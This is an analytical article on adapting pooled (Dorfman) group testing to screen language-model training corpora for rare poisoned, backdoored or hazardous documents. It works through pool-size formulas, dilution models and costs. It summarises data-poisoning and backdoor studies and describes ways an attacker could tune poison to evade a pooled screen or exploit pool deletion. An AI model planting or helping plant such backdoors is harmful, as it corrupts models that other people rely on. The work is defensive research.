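# Pooled screening of training data for rare poisoned or hazardous examples: dilution and the choice of pool size

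## Pooled testing and the search for rare bad examples in training data

Pooled testing, also known as group testing, is a way to find a few defective items in a large collection without testing each item separately. The tester combines several items and runs one test on the mixture. A negative result clears every item in the mixture, so the tester checks items individually only after a positive result. Robert Dorfman proposed the method in 1943 for testing army recruits' blood, and interest in it surged again during the Covid-19 pandemic.

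Developers of large language models have a very similar search problem. They train their models on enormous collections of text, and a very small number of bad documents may be enough to do harm. A good classifier (a program that labels a document, for example as harmful or safe) might recognise such a document, but better classifiers tend to cost more per use. Pooling would spread the cost of one use over many documents. Whether it works depends largely on whether the test can still detect one bad item mixed with many good ones, a question Dorfman could leave to the chemists.

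### Poisoned, backdoored and hazardous examples

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, most of the text comes from the public web. The whole collection is called the corpus, and each document in it is a training example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that anyone can publish a web page and so try to place text in a future corpus.

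A poisoned example is one that somebody planted in the training data to give the model unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, the example is also backdoored. A developer who tests the finished model without the trigger will not see this behaviour, so searching the data before training is attractive. The defender also has the advantage of moving second because, as Anthropic notes, attackers must commit to their documents before the defender inspects the corpus.

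A hazardous example is one whose content teaches dangerous knowledge or behaviour, such as a working protocol for making a pathogen more transmissible. It can enter the corpus without an attacker, and may be there only because a scientist published it in good faith.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining datasets as too large for human scrutiny. Developers rely on cheap automatic filters, which mostly look for spam, the wrong language or poor writing. Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages. Of the pages where the planted comment survived text extraction, 5.5% also passed the filters they took from a current open corpus. A large language model with careful instructions might well catch more, but at an assumed price of one cent per verdict, checking 100 million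 documents one at a time would cost a million dollars.

### Dorfman's two stages

In 1943 the United States Public Health Service and the Selective Service System were trying to find every man with syphilis among those called up for induction. A laboratory analysed each man's blood sample separately for what Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, called "syphilitic antigen". Dorfman suggested that the laboratory mix the sera of, say, five men and analyse the mixture. If it found no antigen, all five men were free of infection. If it found some, it would analyse the five samples individually. One blood draw from each man supplied enough for both stages.

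The same procedure might work on text as follows. A developer has 20 documents, of which only number 13 is poisoned, and splits them in order into four pools of five. The classifier returns one verdict per pool. Three pools test negative, and the developer accepts their 15 documents without testing them individually. The pool with documents 11 to 15 tests positive, so the developer tests those five one at a time and finds number 13. The search takes 4 + 5 = 9 verdicts instead of 20. If every pool had contained a poisoned document, it would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 verdicts, more than without pooling.

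Dorfman gave two conditions for pooled testing to save money. Bad items must be rare, and testing a group must be cheaper than testing its members separately. Blood tests easily meet the second condition, since an analysis costs about the same whether the tube holds one man's serum or a mixture of five. The condition is harder to meet with text because the cost of running a language model grows with the number of tokens it processes, and five documents joined end to end contain as many tokens as the same five apart. Joining them saves only the fixed costs of each call, such as the repeated instructions and any reasoning the model writes before its verdict. A developer could save more by compressing several documents into one short representation, but with a greater risk of losing the trace of the bad one.

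Dorfman explicitly set errors aside, but they matter a good deal in the toy case. If the classifier returns a negative verdict on documents 11 to 15, the developer stops after four verdicts, accepts all 20 documents and trains on document 13. The second stage cannot catch this error because it begins only after a positive result. A false alarm on documents 1 to 5 does much less damage because it only adds five verdicts, which will probably clear the documents.

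### The pool's true label and the classifier's verdict

The prevalence, *p*, is the share of examples in the corpus that are poisoned or hazardous, and the pool size, *k*, is the number of examples in a pool. In the toy case, *p* is 1/20 and *k* is 5. The classifier's single-example sensitivity, Se(1), is the probability that it flags a bad example submitted alone. Pool sensitivity, Se(*k*), is the probability that it flags a pool of *k* examples when at least one is bad. The pool false alarm rate, *f*(*k*), is the probability that it flags a pool of *k* examples when none are bad.

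The OR rule is the assumption that a pool is truly positive exactly when at least one member is positive. It is named after the logical operation OR, which gives 1 if any input is 1 and 0 otherwise. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, uses this operation in its standard "noiseless" model, where the outcome of each test is the OR of the states of the items in it.

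That model assumes that a pool is bad if any item in it is bad (the OR rule), and that the test reports the pool's true label. In Dorfman's case the OR rule was a fact of chemistry, since antigen from one man's serum is still there after mixing. For documents it is nearly a matter of definition, because a pool counts as bad whenever it contains a bad document, whatever the classifier reports. The rule can fail where documents are harmless singly and harmful together. Whether the classifier reports the pool's true label is a separate, empirical question, so establishing the OR rule gives a developer no information about Se(*k*). The classifier's verdict could change with the length of the pool, the position of the bad document in it or the subject of the surrounding documents.

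Dorfman wrote in a footnote that tests for syphilis are "extremely sensitive" and stay positive even at great dilutions. Aldridge and colleagues are more cautious, warning that a large amount of negative blood could dilute the antigen below a detectable level. Someone would have to measure the effect of dilution on a text classifier.

Dorfman also considered tests that measure an amount. If a chemist pools five samples, the impurity of the pool is the mean of the five impurities. Suppose the limit for a single sample is 10%. One sample just over the limit, pooled with four pure ones, gives a pool just over 2%, so the chemist has to retest every pool above 2% to be sure of catching it. Some of those retests will be unnecessary, since five samples at 3% each are all acceptable but their pool would still fail. If mixing lowers a classifier's score in a similar way, its user also has to either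 lower the threshold, which means more unnecessary retests, or risk missing bad examples.

### How rare poison can be

The best evidence on how few documents an attacker needs comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. A model with the backdoor was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They chose this backdoor partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, without further training.

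The attack was scored by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise above 200. With 100, the attack did not succeed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

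Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus. At 0.1%, a figure from that work, poisoning a corpus of 260 billion tokens would take 260 million poisoned tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

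Work from 2026 supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the specific figure of 250. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that act through software tools. Across 161 runs, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, and it never took hold with fewer than 750. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harmful action during pretraining and then put the model through ordinary later training. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of test prompts, even though a prompt counted if any of 32 tries succeeded. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives later training, so 250 is best read as the number of poisoned examples needed for an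 easy backdoor, measured before later training.

Two studies also disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that larger models kept less of the effect after later training. A model with 709 million parameters kept under 15%, while one with 65 million kept about 40%. The experiments differ in the behaviour planted, the range of model sizes and the training, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

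The constant count does not apply to every kind of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the general loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. A developer also has no reason to expect 250, or any other fixed number, of hazardous documents that nobody planted, and has to estimate their prevalence from the corpus itself.

For backdoors, converting the count into a prevalence requires an assumption about document length. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document in the 260-billion-token corpus were that long, there would be about 155 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones would give a prevalence of roughly 1 in 620,000. At 1,000 tokens per document, the prevalence would be about 1 in a million. In a corpus of 12 billion tokens, the standard amount for the 600-million-parameter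 model, the same 250 documents would be about 1 in 29,000, assuming 1,680 tokens per document. As corpora grow, the developer therefore has to search more documents to find the same number of poisoned ones.

Poisoned documents easily meet Dorfman's condition of rarity. Splitting the 155 million documents into pools of 100 gives about 1.55 million pools, of which at most 250 contain a poisoned document. With a perfect classifier, the developer would have to retest at most 25,000 documents.

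A real classifier will miss some poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues conclude that data filters need near-perfect recall, which is another word for sensitivity. The gibberish experiments allow a rough estimate of the sensitivity needed. If 100 documents are too few to plant that backdoor, a screen that removes 150 out of 250 defeats the attack, so a sensitivity of 60% is enough. But an attacker can add documents, and the screen then needs a sensitivity of 90% against 1,000 documents and 96% against 2,500. In the Dorfman procedure, these percentages apply to both stages together, because the classifier has to flag a poisoned document twice, first in its pool and then alone.

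Nobody seems to have measured that figure for text. As of early December 2026, the preprint server arXiv appears to hold no study that runs the Dorfman procedure on poisoned documents, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest work is *FedGT* (2023), which applies group testing to federated learning, where many participants ("clients") train a shared model without handing over their data. The method places clients in overlapping groups, tests each group, and uses the results to identify the malicious clients. Clients contribute model updates rather than text, so even a very good result would not give a value of Se(*k*) for a classifier that reads text.

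## The best pool size when mixing does not weaken the test

Suppose for now that the classifier is perfect, so that it flags a pool of any size exactly when the pool contains a bad document. The best pool size is then the one that requires the fewest verdicts across both stages. Smaller pools require more verdicts in the first stage because there are more pools to test, while larger pools tend to require more in the second because more clean documents have to be retested each time a pool tests positive.

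### The cost formula and its minimum

In the Dorfman procedure each pool of *k* documents gets one verdict, or 1/*k* of a verdict per document. If bad documents turn up independently, each with probability *p*, all *k* documents are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Otherwise every document in the pool gets a second verdict of its own. The expected number of verdicts per document is therefore

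1/*k* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Testing documents one at a time takes one verdict per document, so the formula also gives the number of verdicts needed with pooling as a fraction of the number needed without it. Dorfman used the formula to tabulate the best group sizes for prevalences from 1% to 30%.

When *pk* is small, (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to 1 − *pk*, so the expected number of verdicts per example is about 1/*k* + *pk*. The derivative with respect to *k* is −1/*k*² + *p*, which is zero at *k* = 1/√*p*. At that size both terms equal √*p*, so the total is about 2√*p* verdicts per example, half for pools and half for retests.

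| Prevalence | Best pool size | Verdicts per document | Verdicts for 100 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 0.196 | 19.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | 0.063 | 6.3 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1,000 | 0.002 | 200,000 |

In the last row the corpus holds about 100 bad documents. The developer tests 100,000 pools, finds at most about 100 of them positive, and retests at most about 100,000 documents. If every test cost one cent, whatever the pool size, the bill would fall from $1 million to $2,000.

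A developer will rarely know the prevalence precisely, but the number of verdicts needed changes slowly near the best pool size. A pool twice or half that size needs only 25% more verdicts. A developer who guesses a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in a million will choose pools of 100 and use about 0.01 verdicts per document, which is five times the minimum but still 99% fewer than testing each document singly.

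### Where pooling stops helping

Pooling saves verdicts only if the formula gives less than 1, which means that *p* must be below 1 − *k*^(−1/*k*) for some whole number *k*. This bound is highest at *k* = 3, and Armendáriz, Ferrari and colleagues (2020), in *Group testing with nested pools*, give the limit for Dorfman's two stages as 0.3066. The last line of Dorfman's table is for a prevalence of 30%, just below this limit, where groups of three save 1%.

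Cleverer designs can beat single testing at slightly higher prevalences, but no design does once the prevalence reaches (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Aldridge and colleagues offer an intuition for this number. A test is most informative when its two results are equally likely. At a prevalence of 0.382, a single item tests positive 38.2% of the time and a pair tests negative 38.2% of the time, so the two tests are equally informative. At lower prevalences, the pair's result is more uncertain, so testing the pair is more informative. A poison prevalence of 1 in a million is far below both limits, but the prevalence among documents that an earlier filter has already marked as suspicious might be close to them.

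The formula also assumes that bad documents are scattered independently, so it overstates the number of tests needed if they come in clusters. In *Optimal Dorfman Group Testing for Symmetric Distributions*, Landolfi and Lall (2023) worked out the best grouping for samples whose results are correlated, as they may be when people from one household are tested together. On data from the Covid-19 pandemic, their model partly explained why pooling had needed fewer tests than the formula predicted.

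Keeping related documents together could also reduce the number of verdicts needed to screen text. Suppose poisoned documents come in batches of *m* from one website, and the developer keeps each site's documents together when forming pools. The number of positive pools then falls by a factor of up to *m*. With pools of *k* documents and a prevalence of *p*, screening takes roughly 1/*k* + *pk*/*m* verdicts per document, with a minimum of 2√(*p*/*m*). For batches of ten at a prevalence of 1 in a million, the best pool size is about 3,200, which requires about 0.0006 verdicts per document. An attacker can remove this advantage by spreading the documents over many sites, and a developer who shuffles the corpus before pooling loses it needlessly.

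### Constant errors

Real classifiers make mistakes. The simplest assumption is that they make them at the same rate for every pool size. (Sensitivity that falls with *k* is the subject of the next section.) The developer now retests every document in a flagged pool, whether the pool is bad or clean. At low prevalence almost all pools are clean, so the cost per document is about

1/*k* + *f*(*k*) + *pk*·Se(*k*).

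*A robust pooled testing approach to expand COVID-19 screening capacity* (Bish, Bish and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact version and an approximate best pool size, which is 1/√(*p*(Se − *f*)) in the notation used here. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, this is 6% larger than the best size for a perfect test. Error rates that do not vary with pool size therefore hardly change the best size, but they do change how much a developer gains by using it. The following figures show this for a prevalence of 1 in a million, as percentages of the cost of testing each example singly.

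| Pool size | Pool verdicts | Retests after false alarms | Retests of truly bad pools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.001% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.09% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

At the best size, about 84% of the remaining tests come from false alarms, which no choice of *k* can reduce. Once the pool size reaches 1/*f*, here 100, screening takes about 2*f* tests per document. Larger pools can at most halve that number, because it can never fall below *f*. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises the saving in tests from 98% to 98.8%, a very small gain given that the classifier must then find one bad document among 999 others instead of 99.

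Assuming a constant *f* may well be too optimistic. Suppose instead that each clean document in the pool independently has a 1% chance of setting off the classifier. A pool of 100 clean documents would then raise a false alarm 63% of the time. However rare the poison was, the best pool size would be the same as for a perfect test at a prevalence of 1%, which is 11, and screening would take about 20% as many tests as checking each document individually. So a developer needs to measure *f*(*k*) on clean pools of the intended size, and cannot infer it from results on single documents.

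### Two chances to miss

Because the classifier has to flag a bad document twice, the overall sensitivity is Se(*k*) × Se(1) if the two results are independent. With 90% sensitivity at each stage, the overall figure is 81%, so the procedure misses 19% of bad documents, compared with 10% for single testing. Bish and colleagues make the same calculation for Covid-19 tests, whose published sensitivity estimates went as low as 71%. Two independent stages at 71% would find only about half of all infections. Reaching the 96% overall sensitivity needed against 2,500 gibberish documents would require about 98% at each stage.

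The results are probably not independent, however, because the same classifier reads the same document both times. If it misses a poisoned document written to look like an ordinary recipe in the pool, it would probably have missed it alone as well. Two stages that each catch 90% of poisoned documents together find 90% if their misses overlap completely and 80% if they never overlap. The 81% calculated by assuming independence is thus close to the worst case, and the true loss from the second stage is likely to be smaller. Testing each pool twice helps when misses are random, as with a chance error in sampling serum, but not when the classifier fails to recognise the poison.

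Testing in two stages usually reduces false alarms. Aldridge and Ellis (2021), in *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*, note that Dorfman's method typically produces far fewer false positives than individual testing and slightly more false negatives. With a 1% false alarm rate, individual testing would wrongly flag 1 million of 100 million clean documents. Two independent stages with the same rate would wrongly flag about 10,000. Here too the stages are likely to be correlated, since a clean document that looks bad may cause both alarms, which would make the real number higher.

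### What a pool of text costs

So far a verdict has had one price whatever the size of the pool. For text that a developer joins end to end (concatenation), a better model is that a pool costs *F* + *kc*. Here *F* is the fixed cost of a call, mainly the instructions and the written verdict, and *c* is the cost of reading one document. The first stage then costs *F*/*k* + *c* per document, against *F* + *c* for single testing. However large the pool, the developer still pays *c*, so the largest possible saving is

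*F*/(*F* + *c*).

Blood testing is the case where *c* is almost zero. For text, we can calculate the costs from current prices. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, a large general-purpose model, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It also gave typical lengths of about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form. The calculation here assumes 1,000 tokens of instructions, a five-token verdict, and short posts of 100 tokens.

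Caching cuts the fixed cost of a call from $0.0041 to $0.0003, ignoring the small charge for writing to the cache. The provider stores the processed instructions and, when the next call begins with the same text, charges $0.20 per million tokens for them instead of $4.

| Document | Cost of reading it | Largest saving, instructions not cached | Largest saving, instructions cached |
|---|---|---|---|
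| Short post | $0.0004 | 91% | 43% |
| Web page | $0.01 | 29% | 2.9% |
| Research paper | $0.50 | 0.8% | 0.06% |

The savings are similar at other providers' prices. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Without caching, the savings are identical to those in the table, because output again costs five times as much as input. With caching, they are somewhat larger, at 56% for short posts and 4.8% for web pages, because OpenAI's discount on this model is smaller. Both companies also halve their prices for work that can wait, but this halves both *F* and *c* and leaves their ratio unchanged.

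According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, caching requires the stored text to match exactly and, for Opus 5.5, to be at least 512 tokens long. A developer with 300 tokens of instructions would benefit from adding examples to reach 512, because 512 cached tokens cost less than a tenth as much as 300 uncached ones.

Retests reduce the saving further. If the developer retests a share *r* of all documents, the net saving is (1 − 1/*k*) × *F*/(*F* + *c*) − *r*. For web pages with cached instructions, pools of 100 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the first stage saves about 2.9% and the retests cost about 1%, which leaves a net saving of 1.9%. Testing 100 million pages singly costs $1.03 million, and pooling saves roughly $19,000. The $2,000 bill worked out above was possible only because reading a pool of 1,000 documents cost no more than reading one. For research papers, pooling costs more than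 single testing, even without caching.

The best pool size is also smaller under this cost model. Without false alarms, it is √(*F*/((*F* + *c*)·*p*·Se)). For the web pages with cached instructions, this is about 180, compared with about 1,050 under the flat price. A developer can use even smaller pools, because the first-stage saving is proportional to 1 − 1/*k*, so pools of 20 already capture 95% of the largest possible first-stage saving.

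Concatenation can save more if the model reasons in writing before it answers. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning per call, which costs one cent, the largest saving on web pages with cached instructions rises from 2.9% to 51%. This holds only if the model writes no more reasoning for a hundred pages than for one. If it works through the pages in turn, the reasoning grows with *k*, so its cost belongs in *c* and most of the saving disappears. If it does not, a few hundred words of reasoning may not cover a hundred pages well enough to find the bad one.

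### Long inputs and averaged inputs

Joining documents can even increase the compute needed to read each one. Language models use attention layers, which in their standard form compare each token with every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. A hundred joined documents of equal length need about 10,000 times as many comparisons as one document, or 100 times as many per document. If the comparisons for one document take *a* units of compute, the pooled compute per document is about *F*/*k* + *c* + *ak*, where *c* now covers only the rest of the reading. This is lowest at *k* = √(*F*/*a*), which, unlike Dorfman's optimum, does not depend on prevalence. If *a* is 1% of *F*, the best pool size is ten even for a corpus with no bad documents.

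A developer who buys access to a model may not see this growth directly, but some prices jump when a prompt passes a set length. Anthropic charges a flat rate for Opus 5.5 up to its limit of a million tokens, which is enough for about 399 average web pages and the instructions. For Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheap model for tasks such as classification, the price per token rises fivefold once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, at most 39 average web pages fit under that threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a similar threshold of 272,000 tokens, above which the input price doubles for the whole request. A pool just over either threshold costs far more than two pools of half the size.

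With averaging, the developer runs only the first part of the network on each document, averages the internal features over the pool, and runs the rest of the network once on the average. If the first part takes *e* units of computation per document and the rest takes *S*, a pool takes *ke* + *S*. The shared computation does not grow with *k*, because the average of a hundred sets of features is the same size as one set. If the first part accounts for a tenth of the work, the largest possible saving is 90%, whether the documents are posts or web pages. This is much closer to Dorfman's tube of mixed serum, and researchers have measured savings of this kind in image networks. But a bad document can be diluted as a positive serum sample can, because it contributes only 1/*k* of the average. The developer also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial classifiers.

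### Throwing away the whole pool

A doctor who gets a positive pool has to find out which patient is infected. A developer with a flagged pool of web pages can delete all of them and move on. The classifier then gives one verdict per pool and no others. The share of the corpus lost is the probability that it flags a pool:

*f*(*k*)·(1 − *p*)^*k* + Se(*k*)·(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*), or about *f*(*k*) + *pk*·Se(*k*) when bad documents are rare.

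A developer who deletes every flagged pool loses 1.01% of the corpus with pools of 100, a false alarm rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 1 in a million. Testing documents singly and deleting every flagged one would lose almost the same share at the same false alarm rate. Deleting whole pools also removes more of the bad documents than retesting each document in a flagged pool, because the second test can miss some. The overall sensitivity is Se(*k*), or 90% in this example, compared with 81% for two independent stages.

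Retesting a falsely flagged pool takes *k* verdicts and recovers nearly all of its *k* documents, so each recovered document takes about one verdict. At a cent per verdict, retesting makes sense only if an average document adds more than a cent's worth to the finished model. If the developer deletes flagged pools instead, the best pool size is √(*t*/(*vp*)), where *v* is the value of a document and *t* is the cost of a pool verdict. When a document is worth a hundredth of the cost of a verdict, pools should be ten times larger than Dorfman's optimum, provided the classifier still works on pools that large. For joined text, larger pools save less than this suggests, because the developer still pays *c* to have each document read once.

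Deleting every flagged pool suits rare poison much better than common hazards. If 1% of documents were hazardous, this policy would remove 63% of the corpus with pools of 100, even if the classifier were perfect. The losses may also be uneven. If false alarms occurred mostly on virology or computer security, those subjects would be removed at well above the average rate, and the model would be weaker in them. Attackers could also exploit the policy by planting documents designed to be flagged. In pools of 100, each planted document that triggers a flag causes the deletion of up to 99 innocent ones, so 10,000 of them could remove about 1% of a corpus of 100 million.

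### More stages and overlapping pools

Dorfman's method uses far more tests than the theoretical minimum. Any scheme that classifies every item correctly needs on average at least *p*·log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*)·log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) tests per item. Aldridge and Ellis use this quantity, called the entropy, as their benchmark. At a prevalence of 1 in a million, the minimum for 100 million documents is about 2,100 tests, while Dorfman's two stages need 200,000.

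One way to close the gap is to split positive pools into smaller pools before testing single items. Armendáriz and colleagues worked out the best such scheme for perfect tests. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, it starts with pools of 729 and divides each positive pool by three at every stage, down to single items. This uses 0.018 tests per item, less than a third of Dorfman's 0.063. But a bad document is caught only if the classifier flags it at all seven stages. If the classifier flags it 90% of the time at each stage, independently, it is caught only 48% of the time, and more than half of the poison ends up in the training data. Splitting also saves very little for joined text, because the first reading of every document takes most of the computation and later stages can only reduce the retests.

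The other way is to place each document in several pools at once. In the simplest design, the developer arranges the documents in a square grid, tests every row and every column as a pool, and retests only the documents whose row and column both test positive. *A strategy for finding people infected with SARS-CoV-2* (2020) extends the idea to grids with more than two dimensions. At a prevalence of 1%, the higher-dimensional design uses groups of 35 and 0.12 tests per person, compared with groups of about 10 and 0.2 tests per person for Dorfman's method.

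With joined text, a square grid makes the classifier read every document twice. This can cost less than single testing only if reading a document costs less than the fixed part of a call. Of the six combinations in the table of savings, only short posts with uncached instructions meet that condition. If the developer averages features instead, the second reading costs much less, and the grid can also help catch more bad documents. Retesting every document whose row or column is positive gives each bad document two chances to be detected in the first stage. If the two results are independent and each pool has a sensitivity of 90%, at least one of a bad document's two pools tests positive 99% of the time, but false alarms lead to about twice as many retests.

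## Models of how mixing weakens the signal

The earlier calculations of screening effort assume that sensitivity is the same, such as 90%, for pools of any size. Statisticians have proposed several formulas for how sensitivity falls as a pool grows. They developed these formulas for blood and virus tests, so a developer who wants to apply one to text has to check what it assumes about the signal from the bad item and the noise from the good ones.

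### Hwang's formula

Hwang (1976), in *Group Testing with a Dilution Effect*, supposed that a test can mistake a group with a few defective items for a clean one, especially if the group is large, and that each such mistake causes a loss. Nambiar, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-quantitative group testing for efficient and accurate qPCR screening of pathogens*, credit this paper with the first mathematical model of dilution and give its formula, which in the notation used here is

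Se(*k*) = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*d*)).

The parameter *d* measures the strength of dilution. If *d* is 0, then *k*^*d* is 1 and the sensitivity is 100% at every pool size, as Dorfman assumed. If *d* is 1, dilution is complete and the sensitivity is *p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*), which approaches *p* in very large pools. This sensitivity equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of a bad pool is itself bad, so a developer would detect the same share of bad pools, on average, by testing one randomly chosen document from each.

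When bad documents are very rare, the formula simplifies to Se(*k*) ≈ 1/*k*^*d*, and the prevalence drops out. The table gives the resulting sensitivities.

| Pool size | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 79% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 79% | 63% | 25% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

Hwang added the loss from misses to the cost of testing and looked for the group size with the lowest total. A developer can do the same with pools of documents. If a missed document costs as much as *L* verdicts, the cost per document is about 1/*k* + *pL*(1 − 1/*k*^*d*), leaving out the retests. With a prevalence of 1 in a million, a *d* of only 0.05, and a loss of a million verdicts per miss ($10,000 at a cent per verdict), the best pool size is about 23, compared with 1,000 for a perfect test. Even weak dilution can matter more than the number of verdicts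 if a miss is expensive.

Hwang's formula has no false alarms and makes the test perfect on single items. Nambiar and colleagues also found that it matched real Covid-19 data poorly. Tsirtsis, De and colleagues (2022), in *Pooled testing of traced contacts under superspreading dynamics*, use a more flexible version by Burns and Mauro. For a pool of *k* with *j* positive members, the probability of a positive result is

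*f* + (Se(1) − *f*)·(*j*/*k*)^*d*.

When a very large pool has only one positive member, the probability that the test flags it falls to *f*, the same as for a clean pool. Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted the formula to measurements on Covid-19 pools of up to 50 samples and got a *d* of 0.0455.

Using that value for a pool of 500 would be risky. Jaszkiewicz (2020), in *Modified Dorfman procedure for pool tests with dilution*, tried the same formula on the same measurements, found the fit imperfect, and added a term that lowers sensitivity in proportion to pool size. Tatsuoka, Chen and Lu (2023), in *Bayesian group testing with dilution effects*, use a third curve, which for one positive member is 0.99/(1 + 0.005(*k* − 1)), and consider it comparable to Covid-19 results. For one positive in a pool of 50, the three curves give sensitivities of 83%, 81% and 80%. For one in 500, they give 75%,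 18% and 28%. Whether large pools are predicted to work therefore depends on which curve is used, and measurements on small pools can hardly distinguish them.

### Continuous signals and cut-offs

Hwang's *d* describes how much sensitivity falls but doesn't explain why. Wein and Zenios (1996), in *Pooled Testing for HIV Screening*, modelled the test itself. An HIV antibody test converts a sample's antibody concentration into a continuous reading, and the laboratory calls the sample positive if the reading is above a cut-off. Wein and Zenios assumed that a pool's concentration is the average of its members' concentrations.

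A companion paper, *Pooled Testing for HIV Prevalence Estimation* (Zenios and Wein, 1995), simulates infected samples with a mean concentration of 3.79 and clean ones with a mean of 0.0086. A concentration of *y* gives an average reading of *y*/(1 + *y*), and the test kit's cut-off is a reading of 0.05, or a concentration of about 0.053. One infected sample of average concentration therefore keeps a pool above the cut-off up to a size of about 85. If the infected sample has a tenth of that concentration, the pool drops below the cut-off once it has nine members.

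The obvious remedy for dilution is to lower the cut-off for larger pools, as in Dorfman's example of impure samples. Wein and Zenios concluded that group testing works well only if the rule for releasing, discarding or further testing a pool depends on the pool's size. The pooling procedures in use at the time had no such rule.

Many tests have a limit of detection, a concentration below which they cannot reliably detect their target. Li, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recovery of Sparse Support in Constrained Group Testing*, assume that a pool tests positive exactly when its average viral load reaches this limit. A sample with 100 times the limit is then detectable only in pools of up to 100, provided the other samples contain no virus. Wan, Zhang and Frazier (2021), in *Correlation Improves Group Testing*, describe earlier work in which pooling is equivalent to raising the limit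 of detection.

Real tests are less sharp. Nguyen, Aprahamian and colleagues (2019), in *A methodology for deriving the sensitivity of pooled testing*, extend a probit model, which uses the normal distribution to turn the strength of a signal into a probability of detection. Let *v* be the viral load of the one infected sample in a pool, and let *x*₅₀ and *x*₉₅ be the loads that the test detects 50% and 95% of the time. Leaving out a constant for the number of gene copies in each virus particle, the sensitivity is

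Φ(1.645 × log(*v*/(*k*·*x*₅₀)) / log(*x*₉₅/*x*₅₀)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose *x*₉₅ is four times *x*₅₀ and the infected sample has 16 times *x*₅₀. The test would detect it 99.95% of the time alone, 95% of the time in a pool of 4, 50% in a pool of 16 and 5% in a pool of 64. A sample can thus lose very little in small pools and then almost disappear as the pools grow.

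Nguyen and colleagues average this probability over the course of an infection, because viral load changes greatly over time. They calibrated their model so that an HIV test on a pool of 16 with one infected member has a sensitivity of 88% if the infection is in its first 11 days. In the same model, sensitivity averaged over the whole infection is 99.3%. Dilution mostly affects weak positives, so how much it lowers average sensitivity depends on how common they are.

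A test with a sharp detection limit can still produce a smooth dilution curve. Li and colleagues model viral loads as log-normal (their logarithms follow a normal distribution). With a sharp limit, Se(*k*) is roughly the share of infected samples whose load is at least *k* times the limit, and for log-normal loads that share falls along the same S-shaped curve as the probit. The cause of the curve matters because a repeated test can catch random misses near the limit but not samples that are too weak.

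Signal strength probably varies for text as well. A document that spells out a dangerous protocol may stand out among 99 others where a document with one odd sentence would not. An attacker who knew the pool size could write documents just weak enough to escape detection at that size, so the average signal strength of known poison may be too optimistic an estimate.

### Averaging a classifier's scores

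Clean serum contains almost no HIV antibody, and Zenios and Wein found that the readings of clean samples differed almost entirely because of measurement error. Clean documents, however, also differ in content, so a classifier may score a chemistry lesson as more dangerous than a cake recipe. These differences add noise when a developer mixes the documents.

Suppose an idealised classifier's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 for both clean and bad documents, and the mean is 0 for clean documents and 6 for bad ones. When documents are screened individually, the classifier catches 99.99% of bad ones at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 89% at a rate of one in a million.

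Now let the developer average the internal features of *k* documents and classify the average. If the classifier is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of the features, the score of the average is exactly the average of the *k* scores. If the scores are independent, the calculation is short:

- A clean pool has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*k*.
- A pool with one bad document has a mean score of 6/*k* and the same standard deviation.
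- A false alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33/√*k*.
- The pool sensitivity is therefore Φ(6/√*k* − 2.33).

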